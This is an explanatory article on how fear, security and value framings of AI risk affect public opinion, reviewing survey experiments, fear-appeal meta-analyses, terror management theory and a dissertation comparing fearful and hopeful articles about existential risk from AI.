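# Fear, security and value arguments about AI risk and their effects on public opinion

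## What fear, security and value arguments are, and how their effects are measured

Fear, security and value arguments are ways of persuading the public about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). A fear appeal stresses a threat to arouse fear and so change attitudes or behaviour. A security argument presents AI as a matter of national or public safety, either because AI could enable attacks, weapons or a loss of control, or because a rival country might build it first. A value argument ties AI to something the audience already values, such as children, fairness, dignity or liberty. Campaigners for stricter rules and people who want faster development use all three.

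The dangers range from present harms, which people attribute to systems already in use (bias, misinformation, job loss, harm to children), to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Advocates disagree about which danger to talk about and in what tone. Much of that disagreement is empirical, and researchers have started to test the competing claims, but interpreting the tests requires defining what counts as a different message and what counts as success.

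### Frames

A message's frame is the aspect of an issue that it emphasizes, which suggests what the problem is and what people should do about it. Robert Entman's influential 1993 definition describes framing as selecting parts of reality and making them more prominent, so as to promote a certain view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), an early framing experiment on AI, used his definition. But Druckman (2001) observed that so many fields have adopted the word that it has no single consistent definition.

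The term "framing" covers two quite different things. In emphasis framing, messages raise different considerations about one issue, as when one speaker talks about AI and jobs and another about AI and extinction. In equivalency framing, messages put the same fact in different words. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, told some Americans that 80% of the population lives close enough to a hospital to get adequate emergency care, and told others that 20% lives too far away.

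Someone who reacts differently to the two hospital sentences breaks a basic rule of rational choice, since the facts are identical. The reaction is partly defensible, because speakers tend to pick the gloomy wording when things are going badly, so the wording hints at how the figure compares with what is normal. Reacting differently to a message about jobs and a message about extinction is reasonable, because the claims are different. Nearly all of the public argument about AI is emphasis framing, and so is most framing research. Sahn and colleagues cite a count of 372 political framing experiments in which only 10% used equivalent wordings.

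### One risk, four messages

The four invented messages below are all about the danger that an AI system could break into the computers that run hospitals.

- Fear: "One night an AI could switch off the ventilators in your local hospital, and the staff would have no idea how to stop it."
- Protective security: "Criminals and hostile states could use AI to attack our hospitals. The government must test the most capable systems before companies release them."
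- Race: "China is building AI that could shut down our hospitals. We can defend them only if we build better AI first, and red tape will slow us down."
- Value: "We owe the sick our care. No company has the right to gamble with their lives by releasing an AI that it cannot control."

The protective security argument and the race argument both use the language of enemies and defence, but they recommend opposite things. The race argument is familiar in American politics. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a pollster's report from 2026, lists President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, among those who have argued that regulation could make America lose its technological lead.

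None of the four messages makes only one kind of argument. The security message is also frightening. The race message appeals to fear too, though of a rival rather than of AI, and that fear can affect opinion. Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons depends on whether other nations develop them first. A message about chatbots that harm children would be both a fear appeal and a value frame.

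If the protective security message beats the fear message in a test, the reason might be the mention of hostile states, the fact that only the security message proposes a remedy, or people's dislike of being told about ventilators. To find out, a researcher needs two versions that differ in one ingredient, such as "hostile states" instead of "criminals", and are otherwise word for word the same. Unless researchers comparing "fear" with "security" state which ingredient varied, the result has no clear meaning.

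Changing even one word in a message can affect readers' beliefs in ways the researcher didn't intend. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that people who learn one fact about a scenario revise their beliefs about others. If a description calls a country a democracy, for example, readers also change their guess about where it is. Replacing "a rival" with "China" may likewise make readers think of trade, Taiwan or one-party rule, any of which could affect their answers.

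### How a survey experiment measures an effect

The standard method for such comparisons is the survey experiment. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, researchers assign respondents at random to different versions of a survey. This should make the groups alike in age, politics and prior opinion, apart from chance differences. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

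In March 2020, for example, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults, all of whom read a one-sentence definition of AI. Of these, 504 also read that, according to some, AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another 490 read that it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could spell the end of humanity. Some people in each group also saw pictures of robots or voice assistants, but these were also assigned at random, so they do not bias the comparison. Everyone then answered questions about developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, and the researchers averaged each person's answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

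The group given the hopeful message averaged 2.59 and the group given the frightening one averaged 2.41, a difference of 0.18 points on a scale that spans four points.

How much of that could be luck? The answer depends on how widely individuals vary and on how many of them there are. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group average, was 0.91 in the hopeful group and 0.93 in the other. The standard error of the difference is then

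√(0.91²/504 + 0.93²/490) ≈ 0.058

and a 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors either way, from 0.07 to 0.29. Intervals built like this capture the true difference in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. Zero lies outside this one, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be less than half the measured one or half as large again.

A difference of 0.18 points is hard to compare with a result on a seven-point scale. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation, here about 0.92, to get a standardised effect size (*d*) of about 0.20. Bingaman and colleagues report 0.17, a little less than their printed averages imply. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that the average person in the hopeful group is more favourable to AI than about 58% of the frightened group, compared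 with 50% if the messages made no difference. For yes-or-no questions, researchers usually report the difference in percentage points.

The measured effect of a message also depends on what it is compared with. Another 469 people in the same experiment read only the definition, with no frame, and averaged 2.50, halfway between the other two groups. Neither message differed significantly from that baseline. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the two messages led to different opinions, but it does not establish that the frightening one lowered support for AI. Many headline results compare one message with its opposite, which makes effects look larger than a comparison with no message would.

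### Polls, rankings and focus groups

Much of what advocates know about messages comes from other methods, which answer other questions.

A poll measures how many people agree with a statement on a given day, and the result depends partly on the statement. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found between 59% and 78% support for AI oversight, depending on the question. A poll can also show that people who hold one opinion tend to hold another, but it cannot show that a message that changed the first opinion would also change the second.

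In a message ranking, people choose between messages, and their choices give an order of preference. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), for example, compared themes such as jobs, children and extinction among 1,063 respondents. In MaxDiff, a common form of ranking, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from small sets. The top-ranked message may not change anyone's opinion, since people often rate highest the message they already agreed with.

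Focus groups give a rough sense of how people react to particular words. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which participants register their reactions as they listen, with conservative and liberal men and women. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the storyline that worked across those groups. A campaign can use these findings to draft a message but not to estimate how many voters it would shift, because the groups are small and there is no comparison group that hears a different message or none.

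### What a message can change

Success has several meanings, and they form a rough order from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | How likely is it that AI will cause a major disaster? |
| Worry | How worried are you about that? |
| Policy support | Should the government test powerful AI systems before release? |
| Salience | How important is AI to you compared with prices, crime or health care? |
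| Intention to act | Would you sign a petition about it? |
| Action | Did you sign? |

The evidence suggests that a message can produce one of these effects without coming close to producing the next.

Perceiving a risk and worrying about it don't always go together. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) stress that thinking, feeling and acting are separate parts of an attitude. They also found that the vast majority of survey questions about AI measure thinking, so there is less research on feeling and acting, the parts campaigners most need to understand.

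Worry does not necessarily produce support for a policy. In the experiment by Sahn and colleagues, which covered hospitals, schools, drinking water and marine pollution, negative wording raised anger from 3.06 to 3.73 on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. It raised worry by 0.26 standard deviations. The effect on how much priority people thought the government should give the problem, the question closest to salience, was 0.16. Other respondents read about a federal plan to fix one of these problems, with both the problem and the plan described in terms of either good or bad outcomes. Support for the plan was almost the same with either wording. Because different people answered the two sets of questions, the experiment can't show how a person's worry related to their view of the plan. People may well have judged the plan on its cost, $10 billion a year, and the role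 it gave the government.

People who see AI as risky may support quite different policies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to favour regulating it. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of military AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite. One explanation they offer is the security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears that the other will. Another is that some people who call AI risky may mean that it is important. Both results are correlations, and neither comes from testing a message, but together they cast doubt on the assumption that a more alarmed public is more cautious.

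People who support a policy also often don't act on it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. The statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, a large effect by the standards of this research, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, and around 3% did. The link to the petition came only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced signing. The researchers could not match signatures to messages, so the effect of the warning on actual signing is unknown.

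Health researchers have found the same gap. According to a review of 47 experiments cited in *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of vaccination in Hong Kong, a medium-to-large change in what people intend leads to only a small-to-medium change in what they do. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, a meta-analysis of vaccination studies, found that these interventions had a significant effect on perceived risk (*d* = 0.16) and a non-significant one on intention (*d* = 0.14). The two estimates are almost the same size, but the second has a wider margin of error, so it is still unknown whether the interventions change intention.

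The best single demonstration that an intervention's effect depends on the outcome measured comes from climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured four outcomes for each. Three of the outcomes improved, each most strongly under a different intervention. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most (2.3 points on a 100-point scale), writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most (2.6 points), and stirring up negative emotion raised willingness to share information online the most (12.1 percentage points). The fourth outcome was the only one that took real effort, a tedious screening exercise that funded tree planting. No intervention beat the control group on it, and negative emotion appeared to reduce the number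 of trees. Fatigue may partly explain this, because the interventions that seemed to do harm were also the longest. When the researchers adjusted for length, some of the harm remained and five other interventions showed gains. Negative emotion also seemed to lower support for climate policy among people with low or moderate belief in climate change.

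## How fear appeals work and when they fail

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the early 1950s, mostly to see whether they get people to floss, stop smoking, use condoms or see a doctor. AI policy is a very different subject, but the same basic problem applies. Frightened people can try to reduce the danger or only their fear of it, and reducing the fear is often easier.

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people resist frightening messages. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, some people stopped paying attention, some turned on the speaker and rejected the arguments, and others forgot the message or played down the threat. An early theory therefore held that a moderate amount of fear persuades people, while a large amount makes them disengage. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes two later steps, first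 a model that treated controlling the danger and controlling the fear as separate processes, and then a theory of the judgments people make about a threat. In 1992 Kim Witte combined these ideas in the extended parallel process model, which remains one of the most widely used accounts of fear appeals.

### The extended parallel process model

In Witte's model, the audience for a frightening message makes two judgments, one after the other.

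1. **Threat.** How bad would this be (severity), and how likely is it to happen to me (susceptibility)? Someone who thinks the danger is trivial or remote stops here and ignores the message.
2. **Efficacy.** Would the proposed response work (response efficacy), and could I carry it out (self-efficacy)? Only people who took the threat seriously get this far.

People who see a serious threat and a workable response try to control the danger by doing what the message recommends. Those who see the threat but no workable response control their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or getting angry with whoever raised it. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who persuade themselves that they can text safely.

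Suppose that a campaign group publishes this (invented) warning:

"Companies are building AI systems that will soon outthink every human being. Some of the scientists who know these systems best fear that we will lose control of them and that everyone, including your children, will die."

The severity of the threat is obvious, but many readers will doubt its likelihood, and Witte's model predicts that they will ignore the warning. Readers who do believe it are in a worse position, because the message includes nothing they can do about the threat. The model predicts that they will look for a way to stop being afraid, such as telling themselves that the warning is science fiction, that the scientists want attention, or that somebody will solve the problem.

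Now suppose that the group adds a second paragraph:

"Congress can prevent this. A bill now in committee would make companies pass an independent safety test before they switch on their most powerful systems, as aircraft makers must before a new plane carries passengers. The committee votes on Thursday. Calling your representative takes two minutes, and the number is below."

The comparison with aircraft is meant to raise response efficacy, and the two minutes and the phone number are meant to raise self-efficacy. But including an efficacy statement doesn't guarantee that readers will believe it. They may doubt that the tests would catch a dangerous system, that a law in one country would help if another country went ahead, or that anyone counts the calls.

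The race argument offers a response along with the threat. "China will get there first" implies that American companies should build faster, and most Americans already believe that American companies can build AI. Listeners only have to oppose rules that might slow those companies down. This leaves advocates with less to explain, though it is far from clear that building faster would make anyone safer.

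The model also implies that a failed warning is easy to misread. Someone who calls talk of extinction ridiculous may be suppressing fear, or may have considered the claim and found it implausible. Frightened people need a credible remedy, so a campaigner who assumes that every sceptic is in denial will offer remedies to many people who need better evidence instead.

### What the pooled experiments found

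A small formula makes the main dispute in this field easier to follow. Let T be 1 if a message stresses the threat strongly and 0 if it doesn't. Let E be 1 if the audience believes in the response and 0 if it doesn't. Then suppose that

action = a + bT + cE + kTE

Adding threat changes the amount of action by b when efficacy is low and by b + k when efficacy is high. Nearly everyone in the field expects k to be positive, meaning that fear works better alongside a remedy. They disagree about whether b is negative, so that frightening people without offering a remedy makes them act less, or positive, so that it still makes them act somewhat more.

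The results of single experiments can closely match Witte's model. Wong and Cappella (2009) tested anti-smoking messages on more than 500 people. The frightening version had no effect on intentions when efficacy information was weak (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect when it was strong (*d* = 0.81). Smalec and Klingle (2000) urged people with bulimia to seek help. The frightening message reduced help-seeking when paired with a warning that asking for help would be hard (*d* = −0.60) and greatly increased it when paired with an assurance that asking would be easy (*d* = 1.40), but each comparison included only 22 people.

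Both results appear in *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest meta-analysis of the subject. It pooled 248 independent samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants, and compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined was *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the more frightening message was more in line with it than about 61% of people in the comparison groups.

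That effect is respectable for a message but modest given how scared people were. In the 71 samples that measured fear, the frightening messages raised it by one standard deviation.

Several features of the message made a difference:

- Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of messages without one (0.43 against 0.21).
- Messages that asked for a single act, such as getting vaccinated, had about twice the effect of those that asked for a repeated one, such as exercising (0.43 against 0.21 again, by coincidence).
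- Effects were somewhat larger in samples with more women.
- Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility improved behaviour. For messages that stressed severity alone, the interval for behaviour included zero.

The last of these should worry people who campaign on extinction, because extinction is as severe as a threat can be and most of the doubt is about how likely it is.

The 21 samples that compared high with moderate levels of fear gave no sign that the more frightening messages worked better. The difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, which is wide enough to include a useful gain or a real loss.

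Tannenbaum and colleagues also concluded that there are no identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. This is a claim about averages. No category of message, behaviour or audience that they examined had a significantly negative average effect, but dozens of individual samples had negative effects, and the effects varied between samples by much more than chance would produce. In a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts on messages recommending a medical check, the effect among 52 smokers was −1.57. Some of these negative results must be due to chance, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

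Other researchers have reported backfires too. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes work by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to show the danger of skipping vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Reactions to threatening health messages* discusses earlier experiments in which highly threatening booklets lowered readers' sense of risk. Participants in that paper's own study guessed that the booklets would increase both anxiety and the sense of risk, but they were right only about anxiety. Campaigners who judge a scary message by gut feeling could easily make the same mistake.

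### Why the critics read the evidence differently

Two years before that meta-analysis, Peters, Ruiter and Kok's *Threatening communication* re-examined the same literature under much stricter rules. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately, in every combination, and that measured what people did. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

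In 2018 Kok, Peters and colleagues published an article subtitled "the false belief in fear appeals". *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on the article and summarizes the case against fear appeals, which is that they provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases.

Both sides agree that efficacy matters, but one says fear appeals almost always work and the other says they almost never do, partly because they count different outcomes. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one number. This had some justification, because the three were closely correlated in the studies that measured them all, but few studies did. The critics care most about behaviour and consider a change of attitude a poor substitute. Evidence on behaviour is scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication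 Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

The bigger issue is b, because the 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement doesn't prove that b is positive. People already know that condoms prevent infection and that they are able to floss, so a leaflet that leaves this out may still reach readers who believe it. The 0.21 therefore mixes people who believed they could avert the danger with people who didn't. The design that Peters and colleagues insisted on avoids this problem but excludes nearly all the data. It leaves six studies, so failing to find an effect at low efficacy is weak evidence that there isn't one.

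The two camps also have different audiences in mind. Health campaigns are often aimed at people who find it hardest to change, such as smokers who have tried to quit and failed. If the target audience typically has low efficacy, a technique that needs high efficacy will rarely be the right one, however well it works on average among students.

In a later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) examined which kind of efficacy information makes fear appeals more effective. Albarracín also co-wrote the 2015 analysis, and the two share many studies, so this is not an independent check. They excluded attitudes and kept intentions and behaviour, which left 158 comparisons with an average effect of 0.31. Fear appeals with a statement that the response would work had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those without one. Assuring people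 that they could carry out the response made no detectable difference (0.29 with the assurance, 0.31 without).

This contradicts Witte's model, in which both kinds of efficacy are necessary, but it doesn't refute the model, because only one of the 84 manuscripts had varied the two kinds independently. Bigsby and Albarracín advise always including the information that the response works, and the critics could accept that advice too. On the evidence so far, the first version of the invented AI warning is risky, and the second is more likely to work.

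Another frightening article may have little effect on people who are already afraid. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment in which a more threatening article barely raised the sense of threat (16.86 versus 16.53 on the researchers' scale) and did not raise intentions (57.99 versus 58.12). Most people had presumably already heard the bad news about the pandemic.

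### Do reminders of death make people stop listening?

Some people who work on AI communication make a stronger claim, that warnings of extinction are bound to fail because people can't bear to think about death. They base this on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people know they will die, and this knowledge would paralyse them if they couldn't manage it. They manage it by believing in a worldview that gives their lives meaning and feeling that they live up to it. The theory predicts that when something reminds them of death, they defend that worldview and their self-esteem more strongly.

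In a typical test of terror management theory, some participants write about their own death and others write about an unpleasant but harmless subject. All of them then rate two essays, one by an author who praises the participants' country and one by an author who criticises it. If the theory is right, the people who wrote about death will favour the patriotic author more strongly than the others do.

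The theory also distinguishes two kinds of defence. Immediately after a reminder of death, people play down the danger ("I'm young and healthy"). Later, when they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they bolster their worldview and self-esteem. A message about death might therefore do badly at first and better after a delay.

The evidence for terror management theory looked strong for a long time. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments by Burke, Martens and Faucher found a substantial average effect (*r* = 0.35). A project called Many Labs 4 then tried to repeat one of the classic essay studies. Its final report, published in 2022, found no effect across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required, and that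 an effect appeared when they excluded those laboratories and looked only at the versions the original researchers had helped design. The effect may exist under some conditions, but a campaign shouldn't rest its strategy on it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper that ranked messages about AI, bases its case partly on the idea that people avoid thinking about death, which it presents as a well-established principle of psychology. It infers that most people are likely to dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". In a footnote, it suggests that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk.

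This inference goes beyond the classic experiments, which measured loyalty to a worldview, not whether people ignore warnings. The theory also doesn't establish whether that loyalty would lead people to dismiss a warning or heed it. Someone whose worldview includes a duty to protect the next generation might defend it by taking the warning more seriously.

Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, 89 used frightening messages that mention death. The average effect of these messages was 0.16 when researchers measured the outcome on the same day, 0.79 in the five samples that waited between one day and two weeks, and 0.35 in the 14 that waited longer. All three confidence intervals exclude zero, which is evidence against the idea that people are bound to dismiss such messages.

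These figures are partly consistent with terror management theory, though. Tannenbaum and colleagues report no support for its predictions, but they counted two groups as different only if their 95% intervals didn't overlap, which is stricter than the usual standard. When effects were measured on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16 and messages that didn't had an effect of 0.34. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.076 for the gap of 0.18, which makes it significant by the ordinary test (p ≈ 0.02). The pattern of weaker effects at first and stronger ones later is roughly what the theory predicts. But it could also result from which topics happened to mention death, and with this many comparisons a few will be significant by chance. The researchers also say that their regression analyses led to the same conclusions as their interval comparisons.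 At most, the figures suggest that mentioning death may weaken a message for a while.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also cites as evidence that three years of prominent warnings have not led to mass mobilisation, and that few people search the internet for "AI extinction". Fear of death would explain both, but so would disbelief, boredom, or the lack of anything to do about the risk. The paper's own search data fit badly with the idea that people avoid the subject of death. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose after news stories about suicides linked to AI. Those stories were about death, but people read them because they concerned a teenager whom any parent could imagine as their own.

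That points to the same paper's separate argument that people engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. This argument doesn't depend on terror management theory and may well be correct. If extinction warnings are weak because the danger seems remote, a vivid story or a believable path from today's systems to disaster would help, though neither would reduce a fear of dying.

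The one good argument left for the theory is that messages about human extinction might provoke stronger defences than anything in the health literature. People take comfort in what will outlive them, such as their children, their country or their work, and extinction threatens all of these in a way that lung cancer doesn't. Evidence about smoking and seat belts can't rule this out, so experiments that gave people frightening articles about AI are a better test.

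### Climate change and nuclear war

Climate campaigners have been arguing about whether to use messages of doom for longer than AI campaigners have. Opponents of such messages take their slogan from the title of O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009), *Fear Won't Do It*. Its two British studies explored how people responded to images and icons of climate change. Frightening ones were good at catching people's attention but poor at making them feel personally involved, and some left people feeling that they could do nothing. Images linked to everyday life did better. The studies carefully documented what people said about the images but did not measure whether frightening ones changed anyone's vote or support for a policy, so they don't fully support the claims people have since based on the paper's title.

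Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) reported something closer to a true backfire. They started from the idea that many people need to believe the world is just, so that good people are safe and bad ones get what they deserve. A catastrophe that harms innocent children contradicts this belief, and people can resolve the contradiction by doubting the catastrophe. In the first of two experiments, participants read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. The terrible ending made people who strongly believed in a just world more sceptical about global warming. In the second experiment, the researchers prompted some participants to think of the world as just before showing them a frightening video, and those participants became more sceptical and less willing to cut their own emissions.

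If this is right, it applies to AI, since extinction would be extremely unjust. But fewer than 150 people took part in the two experiments combined, a very small sample for an effect that depends on the audience's beliefs. The two endings in the first experiment also differed in more than their gloom, because only one contained solutions. Witte's model would therefore predict the same result without assuming that beliefs about justice played a part.

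The 63-country test by Vlasceanu and colleagues was hundreds of times larger, and its mixed results for negative emotion support neither the claim that fear works nor the claim that it fails. They are at least compatible with what O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole heard from their participants. Fear gets attention and makes people willing to share a message, but it is much less reliable for getting them to put in effort or for persuading doubters.

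Warnings about nuclear war are the nearest precedent for warnings that AI could cause human extinction. The most famous is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, which around 100 million Americans watched on 20 November 1983. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* counts the film as a success that raised the importance of the issue and mobilised the public, and cites a 1989 study by Schofield and Pavelchak of its impact on attitudes. However, in a 1986 article, William Adams and colleagues compared surveys from before and after the broadcast and found that opinions about nuclear policy had hardly changed.

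One likely reason is that opinions had little room to shift. Americans were already afraid of nuclear war in 1983, and polls had found large majorities in favour of a nuclear weapons freeze, so the film was in much the same position as the COVID article. The comparison between viewers and non-viewers is also weak evidence either way, because people chose whether to watch, and those who didn't still lived through weeks of news coverage about the film.

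The film may have mattered more for its effect on President Reagan than on its other hundred million viewers. He watched it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Historians can argue about how much this contributed to his later arms control policy, but a survey of the public would not measure that kind of effect.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* attributes the film's supposed success partly to what people in 1983 had already seen. They knew pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. There has been no comparable AI disaster for people to remember. This is a reasonable point about how easily people could imagine the danger, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim about death. If reminders of mortality made people stop paying attention, vivid memories of burning cities should have strengthened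 that effect.

### When the remedy is a law

Nearly all of this research concerns things that individuals do for themselves. About 80% of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín pooled were about health. Someone who fears tetanus can get vaccinated and be protected whatever everyone else does. There is no comparable step for someone who fears AI, because protection would have to come from laws, treaties or the decisions of a few companies, and one citizen has almost no effect on any of these.

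When a warning asks people to sign a petition, self-efficacy is high because anyone can sign. Response efficacy is less certain, because people may doubt that enough others will sign, that politicians will take notice, that the law will pass, or that it will work if it does. A frightened citizen could accept the whole warning, sensibly conclude that signing would achieve nothing, and put it out of mind. In Witte's terms this person is controlling fear, but that response may not be irrational.

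Fear appeals may work less well on topics outside health. In the 2022 analysis, 11 comparisons about the environment and society had an average effect of only 0.06 on intentions and behaviour, compared with 0.55 for cancer. In the 2015 analysis, which also counted attitudes, the average for environment and society was 0.24. The gap may mean that fear changes what people think about collective problems more than what they do about them, but the two analyses also used different studies and statistical adjustments, and both included few studies on these topics.

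Supporting a policy is in one way easier than giving up cigarettes, because telling a pollster that the government should test AI systems takes little effort. A person only has to believe that testing would help, not that their own answer will bring it about. A frightening message with a weak remedy could therefore raise support for regulation without increasing the number of people who call their representative. A message that does ask for action will probably do better with a single request, such as a call before Thursday's vote, than with an appeal for years of campaigning.

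A doctor who frightens a patient about cancer can be fairly sure that any resulting action will be against cancer. Someone who frightens the public about AI can't be sure what action will follow, because people disagree about whether to slow down, test more, or develop advanced AI before China does. Whoever offers the most believable remedy can use the fear to promote it.

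## Fearful and hopeful messages about AI: what the experiments found

Students, campaigners and small research groups have run most of the tests of frightening messages about AI, and the quality of these tests varies a lot. Political scientists have run much larger experiments, such as those in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, but these experiments compared themes rather than emotional tones. The best evidence on tone comes from a University of Oxford master's dissertation.

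### A fearful, a hopeful and a mixed article

Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) describes an experiment that randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and the fourth read none. All three articles explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misuses them or they get out of control. The fear article covered only these risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

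People who read Roniger's hopeful message still read that AI could be catastrophic, whereas the hopeful sentence in the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues praised AI itself.

The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 2% of the control group gave existential risk the top rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. If the four groups were the same size, about 6 people in the control group and 27 in the fear group chose that rating. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would then be about 3 to 11 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

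The fear article also cut the share of people who called the risk extremely low to a third of its level in the control group. This counts against the theory that people dismiss extinction because they can't bear to think about it. If denial were the usual response, more people should have chosen the lowest rating. Readers did find the fear article less credible than the others, but this resistance wasn't strong enough to cancel the effect of the fear.

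The articles' effects on policy views in Roniger's study depended on the policy. All three articles raised support significantly above the control group for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs and medical devices. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the three articles did not differ significantly from one another. When Roniger asked about a six-month pause on certain kinds of AI development, the fear article had the strongest effect.

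People who read the fear article or the hope article also expressed stronger intentions to look for more information and to start a conversation about AI risk within six months. These effects were fairly small, and they are weak evidence of what people would do, since few of those who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition did.

The main weakness of the experiment is that it used only one article for each tone. Roniger wrote all three herself to keep them comparable, but she acknowledges that they must have differed in other ways. Perhaps the hope article just had better examples. Using several articles for each tone would have reduced the effect of any one article's quirks.

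The dissertation is unpublished, and Roniger says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so some of her significant results may be flukes. The effect of fear on perceived risk is the least likely to be a fluke, because it appeared on every measure of existential risk she used. The findings about who supports a pause and who intends to read more are less reliable.

### How fear can raise perceived risk but not support for regulation

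It seems odd that the article that most convinced people of the danger did no better than the others at convincing them to support regulation. Roniger looked for an explanation in mediators, the feelings and beliefs through which a message changes an answer. For example, an article might frighten readers, which might lead them to rate the risk higher. Fear's contribution is then the article's effect on fear multiplied by fear's effect on the rating. The contributions of different mediators add up, and some can be negative.

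In Roniger's data, the fear article raised perceived risk mainly through fear, though its lower credibility reduced the effect. Support for regulation was higher among readers who felt more fear, but also among those who found the article credible and those who believed regulation would be effective, and the hope article did better on both credibility and perceived effectiveness. Fear increased support for the pause, while hope reduced it.

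The table below shows how these pieces can fit together. The second column is the gap between the two articles in standard deviations, and the other columns are weights that show how strongly each mediator affects each answer. The numbers are invented, and some of the weights are zero for simplicity, but the signs match what Roniger found.

| Mediator | Fear article minus hope article | Weight for perceived risk | Weight for regulation | Weight for a pause |
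|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | +0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hope | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Credibility of the article | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Belief that regulation would work | −0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Fear article's total advantage** | | **+0.18** | **−0.06** | **+0.24** |

For regulation, the sum is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.06. The fear article produces slightly less support for it, even though fear makes people want regulation, because the article does less to convince them that regulation would work.

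With about 300 people per article, a difference has to exceed roughly 0.16 standard deviations to count as significant. A researcher in this invented case would detect the fear article's advantage on perceived risk and on support for the pause, but no significant difference on regulation. Roniger's result therefore shows that any differences between the three tones in winning support for regulation were too small for her to detect, not that the tones are equally effective.

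A pause is simple, which may explain why belief in the remedy matters less for a pause than for an agency. Someone afraid of what AI companies are building can see that stopping for six months would at least delay it. An agency helps only if its staff can tell a dangerous system from a safe one, and people may reasonably doubt that they can. This fits the extended parallel process model, in which fear persuades people only when they believe the remedy would work. Hope could reduce support for a pause because people who think others are already solving the problem have less reason to want one.

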